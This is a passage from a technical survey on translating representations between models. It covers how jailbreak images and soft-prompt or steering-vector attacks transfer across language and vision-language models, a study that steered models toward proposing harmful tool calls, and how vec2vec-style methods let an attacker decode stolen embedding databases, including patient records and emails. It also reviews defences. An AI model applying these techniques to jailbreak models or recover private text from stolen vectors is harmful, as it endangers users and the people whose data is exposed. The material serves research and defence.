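Partial transfer appeared only between near-copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. In one experiment, the attacked model scored about 87.5%, while three models that started from the same weights but trained on additional data rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data also weakened the transfer. An image fitted after one pass through the data raised the model's score after three passes only from about 30% to about 40%.

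Two models especially relevant to translators started from the same encoder, language model and projector weights. The developers trained one model's projector and language model together from the start, but trained the other's projector alone first. Attack images did not transfer from the first model to the second. Fitting the images on eight closely related models did not help either, although it brought every other target near the maximum score. Changing the projector's training was apparently enough to block the attack.

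Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same lack of transfer in Chameleon, a family of models that has no projector. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which blocks the gradients that an attacker needs. The researchers therefore trained a small network to approximate the conversion and optimized their images through that network.

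Their approximations were also translators, and one shows how an attack can exploit a translator's errors. It mapped the image tokenizer's internal vectors directly to the language model's input vectors. Images fitted through it succeeded for 70% of harmful requests while it was in place, but for none once the researchers restored the real conversion. Images fitted through a second approximation, which predicted tokens instead, succeeded for 71.3% of requests with the approximation in place and 47.5% with the real conversion.

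Images fitted on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon never succeeded on the 30-billion version. On LLaVA-1.6 they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best text attack raised it to 41.3%. The images made with the first approximation are weak evidence about transfer, because they failed even on the 7-billion model when the approximation was removed. The other images are better evidence, because about half of them still worked in that test. Text attacks also transferred poorly to the larger Chameleon, with a success rate of at most 6.3%.

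These failures seem to conflict with the results of Shayegani and colleagues, who fitted pictures using CLIP alone and succeeded on two models. The difference in objectives may explain this. A picture fitted to match the CLIP vector of a real image produces a kind of vector that every CLIP-based projector was trained to handle. A picture fitted on the final answer can instead depend on peculiarities of one projector and one language model. No experiment has compared the two objectives on the same set of models.

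### Two models, one function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. Data-space attacks, which alter the input, can transfer, but representation-space attacks, which alter an internal vector, generally don't unless the two models' representations are aligned. They class jailbreak images as representation-space attacks because an image reaches the language model as a set of internal vectors.

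Their proof uses two models that compute the same function. The first computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a representation with H numbers and w is a fixed vector called the readout. Take any invertible matrix Q, and let the second model have the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw. (Vectors are columns here, so matrices multiply them from the left.) Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

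The outputs are equal for every input, including altered ones, so a data-space attack does exactly the same harm to both models.

Now suppose that an attacker adds a vector δ to the representation. The first model's output changes by w·δ. If the attacker adds the same δ to the second model's representation, its output changes by

(Qᵀw)·δ = w·Qδ.

The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means the models have the same readout. For example, let w = (2, 0) and δ = (0.5, 0), so the harm to the first model is 1. If Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise, then Qδ = (0, 0.5) and the harm to the second model is 0. If Q is a half turn, the harm is −1, so the attack pushes the output the opposite way.

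To see what usually happens, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. Among vectors δ of a given length, the one that points along w does the most harm to the first model. The fraction of this harm that reaches the second model is

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖²,

the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of its H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H. R is therefore usually about 1/√H in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The average of |R| is close to √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, the width of several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%.

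Strong transfer is much rarer. The proof gives the bound

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2),

so with 4,096 dimensions the chance that R exceeds 10% in size is below three in a billion. The paper summarises this as harm falling exponentially with the dimension, but that is true only of the chance of strong transfer. The average harm falls with the square root, so a model needs four times as many dimensions to halve it.

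### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds and classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They fitted a single perturbation to make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the output of a chosen layer. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on other networks as on the ones they were fitted on. Perturbations of internal layers transferred much less well, though some fitted at the first layer they tried succeeded. Fitting on up to seven networks at once did not help.

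For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sequences of freely adjustable vectors placed before the vectors of the user's text. They fitted soft prompts on eight models from three groups, with all models in a group having the same width, and copied them to other models in the same group, where they had almost no effect. However, the fitting was unstable, and results varied greatly between runs even on the model a prompt was fitted on.

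Soft prompts copied between models failed, which was not surprising. Independently developed models' vectors for the same text had an average cosine below 0.05. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found in 2014 that a network can't use another network's raw coordinates, even without an attacker.

Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on three datasets and saved copies along the way. The average cosine between any two versions was above 0.9, and many attacks worked as well on other versions as on the one they were fitted on. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that geometry caused the transfer, since versions of one model also compute nearly the same function from their internal vectors.

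Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, which ignores rotations, while their cosine similarities were near zero. Two models that differ mainly by a rotation would show this pattern, and a translator could map between them. But high CKA scores alone can't show that a useful translator exists, because *Convergence Without Understanding* found them even for models with random weights.

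Gupta and colleagues optimized text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, without using any images. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were often higher when the models shared a language model. They then used only the language model to optimize perturbations to the vectors that the projector outputs for an image. These perturbations transferred to other models, unlike the jailbreak images of 2024.

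They infer that the projectors prevent jailbreak images from transferring. Attacks applied just after the projector did transfer, even though the models' representations of ordinary images were dissimilar there. These findings are compatible because the harm (Qᵀw)·δ depends on the second model's readout and doesn't contain φ(x). The same δ can do similar harm if the language models respond to it in similar ways. If the attacker changes pixels instead, each projector turns the same change into a different δ.

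Calling an image a representation-space attack is still problematic because both models receive the same pixels. If they computed the same function of the image, the first half of the proof would guarantee perfect transfer. Since transfer fails, vision-language models must respond differently to jailbreak images, even when they describe ordinary images similarly. The projector could plausibly cause this difference, but the theorem does not show that it does. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation.

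### What a translator does to an attack

In the proof and the soft-prompt experiments, the attacker copies δ from one model to the other unchanged. Gupta and colleagues do not consider what happens if a translator converts it, but their algebra extends easily to that case. The translator that exactly converts the first model's representations into the second's is T = Q⁻¹. If the attacker changes the first model's vector to φ(x) + δ, the second model receives Q⁻¹φ(x) + Q⁻¹δ. The harm is then

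(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹δ) = wᵀQQ⁻¹δ = w·δ,

the full harm that the attack does to the first model. In the example with the quarter turn, T converts δ = (0.5, 0) into (0, −0.5), the second readout is (0, −2), and the harm is 1 again. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a perfect translator would raise the typical harm from 1.2% of the original to 100%.

A fitted translator will have some error E, so that T = Q⁻¹ + E. The harm becomes

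w·δ + (Qᵀw)·Eδ.

The second term can weaken or strengthen the attack. Suppose Q is a rotation, δ points along w, and E shrinks every vector to at most a tenth of its length. This error term is then at most a tenth of the original harm in size, so the attack does between 90% and 110% of that harm after translation.

Ordinary accuracy tests measure Eφ(x), the error on unaltered vectors, so a translator could have a small Eφ(x) on all its test inputs and still have a large Eδ. If an exact linear map exists and δ lies along a principal component of the calibration data, ridge regression passes on the same fraction of the attack as of ordinary information, s²/(s² + λ), so it blocks attacks only along directions where it also loses legitimate content.

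In this calculation, an attack passed through a perfect translator harms the second model exactly as much as it harmed the first, and only the error term can add to that harm. The calculation therefore does not show that an accurate translator creates a new weakness, but the translator does remove the protection the second model had from using different coordinates. This matters most if an attacker can write to the source model's stored vectors, or if the source is easier to attack than the target. Real language models process their vectors through many nonlinear layers instead of one linear readout. Researchers did not test optimised attacks through cache mappers until 2026.

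### Steering vectors carried by learned maps

Research on steering vectors provides a partial test. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more often. They often find one by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. Adding a steering vector is mathematically the same as adding δ, so a translator that can carry steering vectors between models might also carry an attack.

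Several studies in 2025 used learned maps to transfer steering vectors between language models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a least-squares map between the vectors that two models use to predict tokens. Steering vectors transferred from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters influenced the 8-billion version, usually with trends similar to those of the original vector. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), translated vectors made a model answer in some languages but not others, and worked less well for formatting instructions.

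An affine translator maps a representation x to Ax + p, but it should map a steering vector v to Av. A steering vector is a difference between two representations, so the offset p cancels when one translated representation is subtracted from the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless keeps p when it maps steering vectors from small models to large ones.

The experiment closest to an attack came in 2026. Oozeer and colleagues had reported at a 2025 conference that learned maps can transfer safety-related interventions between language models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extends to harmful tool use. They looked for a direction in a small model's activations associated with proposing harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They translated this direction into a larger model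 with a ridge map between each model's 256 strongest principal components. They calibrated the map only on harmless inputs and dropped the offset.

The table shows by how many percentage points the direction raised the share of responses that proposed a harmful call. The last column gives the effect of a direction found in the larger model itself.

| From smaller to larger model | Translated direction | Larger model's own direction |
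|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. They are a reasonable substitute for an untranslated vector, which can't be copied directly between models of different widths. Subtracting the translated direction instead of adding it made Ministral safer by about 8 points and Llama by about 35. So a map fitted on harmless data can transfer a direction that affects harmful behaviour, as the algebra predicts.

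Only the Qwen result is both large and free of an obvious alternative explanation, though little evidence supported the choice of layer. The effect in Ministral was small. In Llama, a control direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the translated direction did. Part of the Llama effect may therefore come from large shifts along any direction in which activations naturally vary. Language models made all the judgements, and in one audit two of them gave different judgements on 59% of the 952 Llama responses.

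Bonás and colleagues rescaled each translated direction to unit length and chose its strength by testing the larger model. Their experiment therefore tested whether the map preserves direction. It did not measure how much of the original effect survived translation, although the derivation also predicts the effect's size. An attacker who could write only to the source's vectors could not make these adjustments inside the target.

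### Conflicting results on transfer

Other researchers have reported jailbreak images that do transfer. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes images that work on several models they were not fitted on, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Gupta and colleagues list three ways the successful studies differ from that of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some change an image's visible meaning, some aim only for toxic language, and some, including one by Hu and colleagues (2025), seek a particular output instead of compliance with any request. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference matters.

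None of them obviously explains the result of Niu and colleagues, who also sought images that jailbreak a model across many requests. Until someone runs both methods on the same models with the same judge, the safest conclusion is that transfer is difficult with the methods Schaeffer and colleagues used. They say they do not rule out transfer.

In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report that latent-space attacks often transfer better than attacks on pixels. The apparent disagreement with Gupta and colleagues may come from different definitions. Guo, Qian and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image, and an attacker can use a model's internal vectors to design one. Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, this would still be a data-space attack, because the second model computes its own representation of the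 altered image. Zhang and colleagues' illusions are attacks of this kind.

One proposed explanation for why data-space attacks transfer is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks can learn thresholds that suppress this interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that make the interference add up.

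Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in small linear networks. An encoder Wₑ compresses the input, and each class k has a readout vector wₖ. The best way to push the network from class j to class k is to change the input in proportion to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

If a second network has the same vectors rotated by Q, this becomes WₑᵀQᵀQ(wₖ − wⱼ), which is unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity. Networks that differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attack on the input.

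Stevinson and colleagues then varied how strongly the input features were correlated, because stronger correlations force separately trained networks to arrange their features more similarly. Attacks transferred 5% of the time with uncorrelated features, 33% when features were correlated in pairs and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. In vision transformers, the overlaps between class vectors predicted which classes an attack would disturb, most clearly when the networks had to compress many classes into few dimensions. The evidence that shared geometry governs transfer comes mainly from the small networks.

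This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that data-space attacks transfer regardless of representation, because their proof assumes that the models compute exactly the same function. The small networks were all more than 95% accurate, yet with uncorrelated features their attacks rarely transferred, so similar accuracy is not enough. In a linear network, the inner products between encoder and readout vectors determine the output for every input. Two such networks with the same geometry up to a rotation therefore compute the same function, and under either explanation, attacks should transfer between them.

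Gupta and colleagues suggest that if large models' representations are converging, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, a single representation-space attack might eventually work on many models. The convergence it describes would not be enough, because it still allows an arbitrary rotation between two models' representations, so a δ copied from one model to the other would do as little harm as before. But convergence would make it easier to fit an accurate translator, which would adapt the attack to the other model.

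## Translating text embeddings without paired texts, 2025 and 2026

The attacks on vision-language models went through translators that developers had built, but an attacker can also build a translator to interpret stolen vectors. Many search systems use an encoder to turn the text of each document into a single vector, called an embedding, and find documents by comparing these vectors with the embedding of a query. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has copied a database of these vectors but has neither the documents nor the encoder. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of another encoder that the attacker can use, so that existing tools can extract information about the texts.

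### Attacks that need the encoder

Embedding inversion attacks reconstruct text from its embedding. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) notes that people often assume embeddings are safe to expose because humans can't read them. Vec2Text, published in 2023, starts with a guess at the text, then repeatedly embeds the guess and corrects it using the difference between its embedding and the stolen one. The attacker must be able to query the encoder and needs many texts with their embeddings to train the attack. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) also assumes a known encoder that the attacker can query, as anyone can with a commercial one.

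Some of the attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues review already contain translators. ALGEN fits a linear map from the victim's space to the attacker's. Zero2Text fits a ridge regression in the other direction and updates it while searching for the text. Both require queries to the victim's encoder.

The attacker in the vec2vec scenario can't make such queries and knows only that the documents are texts in a certain language. The attacker therefore has no matched pairs and can't use least squares or Procrustes directly.

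### How vec2vec works

Let M₁ be the unknown encoder and M₂ the attacker's. vec2vec trains five small networks together. The input adapters A₁ and A₂ convert vectors from the two encoders into a common latent space, a shared backbone T processes them there, and the output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert the results into the space of either encoder. The two translators are

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂,

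where F₁ leads from M₁ to M₂ and F₂ leads back. Combining A₁ with B₁ instead gives R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁, which returns a vector to its own space, and R₂ does the same for M₂.

The training data are two collections of vectors, one from each encoder, with no text in common. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss works as it did for Conneau and colleagues' word vectors: the five networks learn to fool others, called discriminators, that try to tell translated vectors from real ones. Further discriminators try to tell which encoder a latent vector came from.
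- The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖R₁(x) − x‖², plus the same for R₂. It penalises the loss of information on the way through the latent space.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², plus the same for the opposite round trip.
- The vector space preservation loss penalises translated vectors whose inner products with each other are inconsistent with those in the target space.

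None of these losses compares a translation with the correct answer, which the attacker doesn't have. Suppose F₁ is a rotation Q and F₂ is its inverse Qᵀ. The round trip gives QᵀQx = x for any rotation, including a wrong one, and every rotation leaves all inner products unchanged. Only the discriminators can then reject a wrong rotation, by detecting that the translated cloud of vectors differs from the real one. If the cloud looked the same after a half turn, they could not detect a translator that was off by a half turn. For the method to work, the cloud's shape must therefore be irregular and, as with unsupervised word-vector maps, nearly the same for both encoders.

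Jha and colleagues call this assumption the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of input converge to a universal latent space, even if their data and architectures differ, and that a translation between their representations can be learned without matched pairs. Huh and colleagues had proposed only the convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) notes that even this original hypothesis remains an observation, and proves a version of it for JEPAs, a family of models that learn by predicting one representation from another. If two kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world, the models' solutions coincide up to a rotation. The theorem does not cover the text encoders in the vec2vec experiments, and even when a rotation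 exists, an attacker may not be able to find it.

### Matching texts on the training domain

Jha and colleagues tested five text encoders built on older language models: GTR on T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and E5, GTE and Stella on BERT. For each pair of encoders, they trained vec2vec on two sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia text. They then translated the vectors of new passages and compared each translation with the target encoder's vectors for 8,192 passages. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest vector belongs to the same passage.

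It was above 0.9 for 18 of the 20 combinations of source and target. The exceptions were GTR to E5 (0.84) and E5 to GTR (0.82). Random guessing would almost never succeed.

However, the six combinations among E5, GTE and Stella are weak evidence for vec2vec, because these encoders' vectors match each other with a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.99 without translation. All three encoders are built on BERT and have apparently kept much of its coordinate system. The other 14 of the 20 combinations are a better test, because untranslated vectors score 0.00 on them.

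CLIP, which was trained partly on images, was harder to translate to and from. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 for translations into its space and from 0.00 to 0.72 for translations out of it.

### Tweets and patient records

Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators, without retraining, to 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records. The table gives top-1 accuracy for five combinations, followed by the average cosine between translated and true vectors.

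| From, to | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Patient records | Patient records, untranslated | Cosine, Wikipedia text | Cosine, patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GTE, Granite | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Granite, GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GTE, E5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stella, GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

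The paper describes the translators as robust to inputs unlike the training data. The results on tweets support this, since accuracy was at least 0.80 for every combination except GTR to E5, although the correct match is easier to find among 800 candidates than among 8,192. On patient records, accuracy for the 14 combinations of encoders with different backbones ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 and was below 0.3 for 11 of them, which does not support the claim.

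Stella and GTE stayed at 1.00, as they would have without a translator. For the other BERT-based combinations, translation made matching worse. GTE vectors matched the right E5 vector for 98% of patient records before translation and 54% after. The records are therefore distinct enough to be matched across these two encoders, and the translator made them less distinct.

Translation preserved some information even in the worst case, from GTR to E5. The correct record ranked 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance.

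### How cosine similarity hides the failure

The average cosine barely moved while the matching collapsed. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the target encoder's vectors for n texts, each of length 1, and let m be their mean. Suppose a useless translator ignores its input and always returns m. Its average cosine with the true vectors is

(1/n) Σ m·vᵢ / ‖m‖ = m·m / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖.

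If an encoder places all patient records in a narrow region, their mean m has a length close to 1, so the useless translator scores close to 1. With ‖m‖ = 0.9, it would score 0.9 without distinguishing any two records.

One of the paper's baselines behaves much like this. It uses optimal transport to spread each source vector over the candidate target vectors, and its translation is the weighted average of those candidates. When translating embeddings of patient records from GTR to E5, it had an average cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.00 and its average rank was near chance. On Wikipedia text, both methods had a cosine of 0.83 for the same pair of models, but top-1 accuracy was 0.00 for the baseline and 0.84 for vec2vec.

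Average cosine therefore mostly measures whether a translator places embeddings in the right region of the target space. Matching depends on the small differences between texts within that region, so an evaluation should report ranks or top-1 accuracy, or subtract the mean vector before computing cosines.

### What the translated vectors revealed

An attacker can learn something from a translation that is too inaccurate for matching. To infer a tweet's topic, Jha and colleagues embedded the names of 19 topics with the target encoder and chose the one nearest to the translated vector. The chosen topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. With the target encoder's own embeddings of the tweets, it was correct for 24% to 34%, so translation did little to reduce accuracy, which was low even without it.

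For patient records, they searched 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest was correct. Across the 14 combinations of encoders with different backbones, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% using the target encoder's own embeddings. Translation beat the untranslated vectors in 12 of these combinations but did worse in all six combinations of BERT-based encoders. Some of the diseases the attack identified, such as alveolar periostitis, never appear in the training text.

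Jha and colleagues also tried the more ambitious task of reconstructing the text. They gave translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, to an inversion method that needs no training for a particular encoder. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each result leaked any information about the original. For the best combinations of encoders, it flagged leaks for 80% of the emails and, in a similar test, 67% of tweets. The leaks included names, dates, financial details and lunch orders. But leaking any information is a weak criterion. One email asking for approval of an expense report was reconstructed as a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the subject but little else.

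### Failed runs and the data an attacker needs

Adversarial training often fails. With two BERT-based encoders, 14 of 15 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights reached 80% top-1 accuracy. With encoders of different backbones, only 3 of 15 did. The main results come from the best of several runs, and each full run took one to seven days on a GPU.

In translation from GTE to GTR, the method also failed when any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss or the latent discriminators was removed, or when its settings were untuned. In each case, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00, while cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.58.

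The attacker needs a fairly large database of stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues kept a million GTR vectors, which an attacker can compute, and reduced the number of GTE vectors, which represent the stolen ones. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 with 500,000 GTE vectors, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

These experiments also gave the attacker an advantage. The training vectors from both encoders came from Natural Questions, even when the attack targeted patient records. Someone who had stolen only a hospital's database would have to train on the hospital's vectors from one encoder and on vectors of whatever texts were available from the other. The two sets of vectors might then differ in shape because the texts differ. But the translator would also have trained on vectors of patient records, so the results on patient records could underestimate or overestimate how well such an attack would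 work.

### A linear successor

Five months after vec2vec, Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced adversarial training with a linear map, returning to the Procrustes fit that earlier researchers had used for word vectors. Those methods could rely on vocabularies in which most words have a counterpart, whereas two collections of sentences may not share a single one. Dar looks for groups of sentences on common themes instead:

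1. Subtract the mean from each collection and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each collection into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres.
3. Pair the clusters so that the two tables of cosines agree as well as possible.
4. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times, and use the paired centres as anchors for relative representations.
5. Match each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors whose relative representations are most similar, and fit a Procrustes map to these artificial pairs.
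6. Translate the vectors with this map, match them again by proximity, and refit. Repeat this many times, then make one final correction using new clusters.

If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables of cosines, step 3 looks for the pairing π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬᵢⱼ Sᴮ_π(i)π(j).

For example, suppose the source has clusters 1, 2 and 3, with cosines of 0.8 between 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. The target has clusters a, b and c, with cosines of 0.3 between a and b, 0.8 between a and c, and 0.1 between b and c. The cosines match only if 1 corresponds to a, 2 to c and 3 to b. If clusters 1 and 2 were equally similar to 3, swapping them would leave the cosines unchanged, so the cosines could not determine which target cluster each one corresponds to.

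Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, set aside 8,192 for testing and divided the rest between the two encoders. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 accuracy, averaged over three runs, was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 combinations. Translation from GTR to E5 reached 0.98, compared with 0.84 for vec2vec. Translation between GTR and GTE needed 30 clusters and still occasionally settled on a poorer map, but even then about 90% of the nearest matches were correct.

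Dar's translator is more accurate than vec2vec but has lower reported cosines, at 0.49 for GTR to E5, because Dar measured them after subtracting the mean, which accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length. The results also suggest that text encoders differ mostly by a rotation on this kind of text, although averaging successive maps lets the final one depart slightly from a pure rotation. Dar did not test tweets or patient records.

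### Later tests of unpaired translation

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, compared vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders, with 250,000 Natural Questions passages on each side. They measured error as the share of wrong candidates that are closer to a translated vector than the right one is, so chance is 0.5. Over five runs per pair, the average error was 0.4094 for vec2vec and 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec. With 8,192 candidates, an error of 0.0003 means that, on average, two or three wrong passages ranked ahead of the right one.

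This result for vec2vec is much worse than the original, probably mainly because Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, while Schnaus and colleagues averaged over all of theirs. An attacker without matched pairs can't measure top-1 accuracy, so they can't use it to pick the best run.

Schnaus and colleagues also improved the pairing of clusters with a better solver. In a test on GTR and GTE, the map fitted to the first matches had an error of 0.07 or 0.08 when the clusters were paired with mini-vec2vec's method and 0.000 when they were paired with the new solver. A good map therefore existed, but the weaker search failed to find it, much as unsupervised word-vector methods failed to find usable maps for Finnish and Greek.

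The same approach found only a coarse correspondence between images and text, whose clouds of embeddings are less alike. On photographs and captions from one collection, Schnaus and colleagues reached an average error of 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and near-chance results for vec2vec. Their error rose to 0.236 when the captions came from a different collection. A thief whose own texts differ from the stolen ones faces a similar mismatch, and the result suggests that this makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

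The similarity of two spaces, measured by CKA, predicted well whether translation would work on data including brain recordings, galaxies and tissue samples. But computing CKA requires matched items, and Schnaus and colleagues say there is still no reliable way to tell from unmatched data whether two spaces are similar enough to translate between.

Researchers disagree on whether the fitting objective can fill this gap. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, rotate one cloud until its dense regions overlap with those of the other. High overlap went with a good map in their experiments, so they restarted the search and kept the best result. Joining two CIFAR-10 classifiers this way gave 72.80% accuracy, against 73.48% with a Procrustes map fitted on known pairs. But the method often still needed anchors for CLIP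 embeddings and for English and French word vectors.

In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that the objective can be high even when the matches are wrong. Schnaus and colleagues' method failed in 68 of 105 runs between image and text encoders, by a strict criterion of 0.05 on the same error measure. Pooling seven sets of image features and three sets of text features before fitting the map eliminated the failures. Yin and colleagues can also detect bad maps by checking whether other pairs of encoders support the same matches. A thief usually couldn't run this check, because it requires vectors for the same items from a second source encoder, and the stolen database holds vectors from only one.

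Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, question whether a single map for a whole space is the right goal. They compared the distances between texts in embeddings from Mistral and OpenAI, and found correlations above 0.8 for short distances but near zero for long ones. A rotation preserves every distance, so none can map one space exactly onto the other. This need not contradict the success of mini-vec2vec, which used other encoders and needed only to bring each vector closer to its match than to any other.

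Chen and colleagues instead describe each vector by its distances to nearby anchors. They start with a few known pairs as anchors and add the most reliable new matches. With 15 known pairs, they recovered over 90% of the matches between Mistral and OpenAI embeddings of a collection of financial questions. They propose the method for merging databases, but it could also help an attacker who already knows a few of the stolen documents and suspects that many of the others are public. The attacker could identify a document by linking its stolen vector to a public text, without having to invert the vector.

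### Protecting stored vectors

Keeping the encoder secret offers limited protection, since mini-vec2vec can translate embeddings from an unknown encoder. An attacker may also be able to identify the encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues did so for search systems that draw on public documents, without seeing the vectors or the order of the results. They sent queries and compared the documents returned with those that each candidate encoder would have retrieved. If the attacker can query the encoder, they can invert its embeddings without a translator.

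Adding noise to the stored vectors makes inversion harder but also changes the distances that search relies on. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that only very small perturbations preserve useful retrieval, which makes it difficult to have both privacy and accuracy. Another proposed defense is to multiply every vector by a secret number, but an attacker can undo this by scaling the vectors back to length 1.

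*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tested such defences against an attacker who adapts to them. The researchers retrained Vec2Text on vectors altered by each defence, then measured how much text it recovered.

A secret rotation does not reduce search accuracy if the system rotates the queries too, because all inner products stay the same. For vectors with 768 entries, it adds about 590,000 multiplications per query. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this defence on 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but still stored. On ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original wording reappears in the same order, Vec2Text scored 0.207 on unprotected vectors and 0.073 on rotated ones. When the researchers took the rotation matrix from the server's configuration and reversed the rotation, the score rose to 0.215.

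An attacker might not need the matrix, because a rotation leaves the cosines between cluster centres unchanged, and mini-vec2vec uses these cosines to find its first matches. An attacker with the same encoder and enough similar text could try to recover the rotation from the vectors alone. That should be easier than translating between two different encoders, whose cosines agree only approximately. *Ghost Vectors* did not test this attack.

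To protect deleted vectors, *Ghost Vectors* proposes encryption with keys that the database periodically replaces and destroys. Unlike a rotation, encryption doesn't preserve the vectors' geometry, so a translator can't align them. But an ordinary search system must decrypt vectors still in use before comparing them, and an attacker who gains access at that point can copy the decrypted vectors.

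## Mapping internal states between language models, 2026

vec2vec and mini-vec2vec convert one vector per text. A cache mapper has far more to convert, because the KV cache of a large language model can hold about a thousand vectors for each token. Several research groups built such mappers in 2026.

### What the cache stores

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, each with its own keys and values in the cache. To process a new token, a head computes a query q from that token and compares it with the stored keys. If keys have d dimensions, the token at position t gets the weight

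aₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

and the head outputs the weighted average Σ aₜvₜ. The new token receives nothing else from the earlier text, so a model with a suitable cache doesn't need the text itself.

A mapper lets the target model skip prefill, in which it runs every token through all its layers to fill its cache. Heo and colleagues found that prefill of 32,768 tokens took Qwen3 32B 6,975 milliseconds. Converting the cache of Qwen3 14B took 278 milliseconds, which is about 25 times as fast. For 64 tokens, conversion was about four times as fast as prefill.

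These timings leave out some of the work in a real handoff. In *CacheBridge*, Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) installed the same mapper in a serving system that spread each model over four GPUs. The handoff took 2.8 times as long as rereading 8,000 tokens, and the system spent most of that time waiting for data to move between processors. With their own mapper and a redesigned handoff, it took about a sixth as long as rereading 32,000 tokens.

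### NVIDIA's ridge mapper

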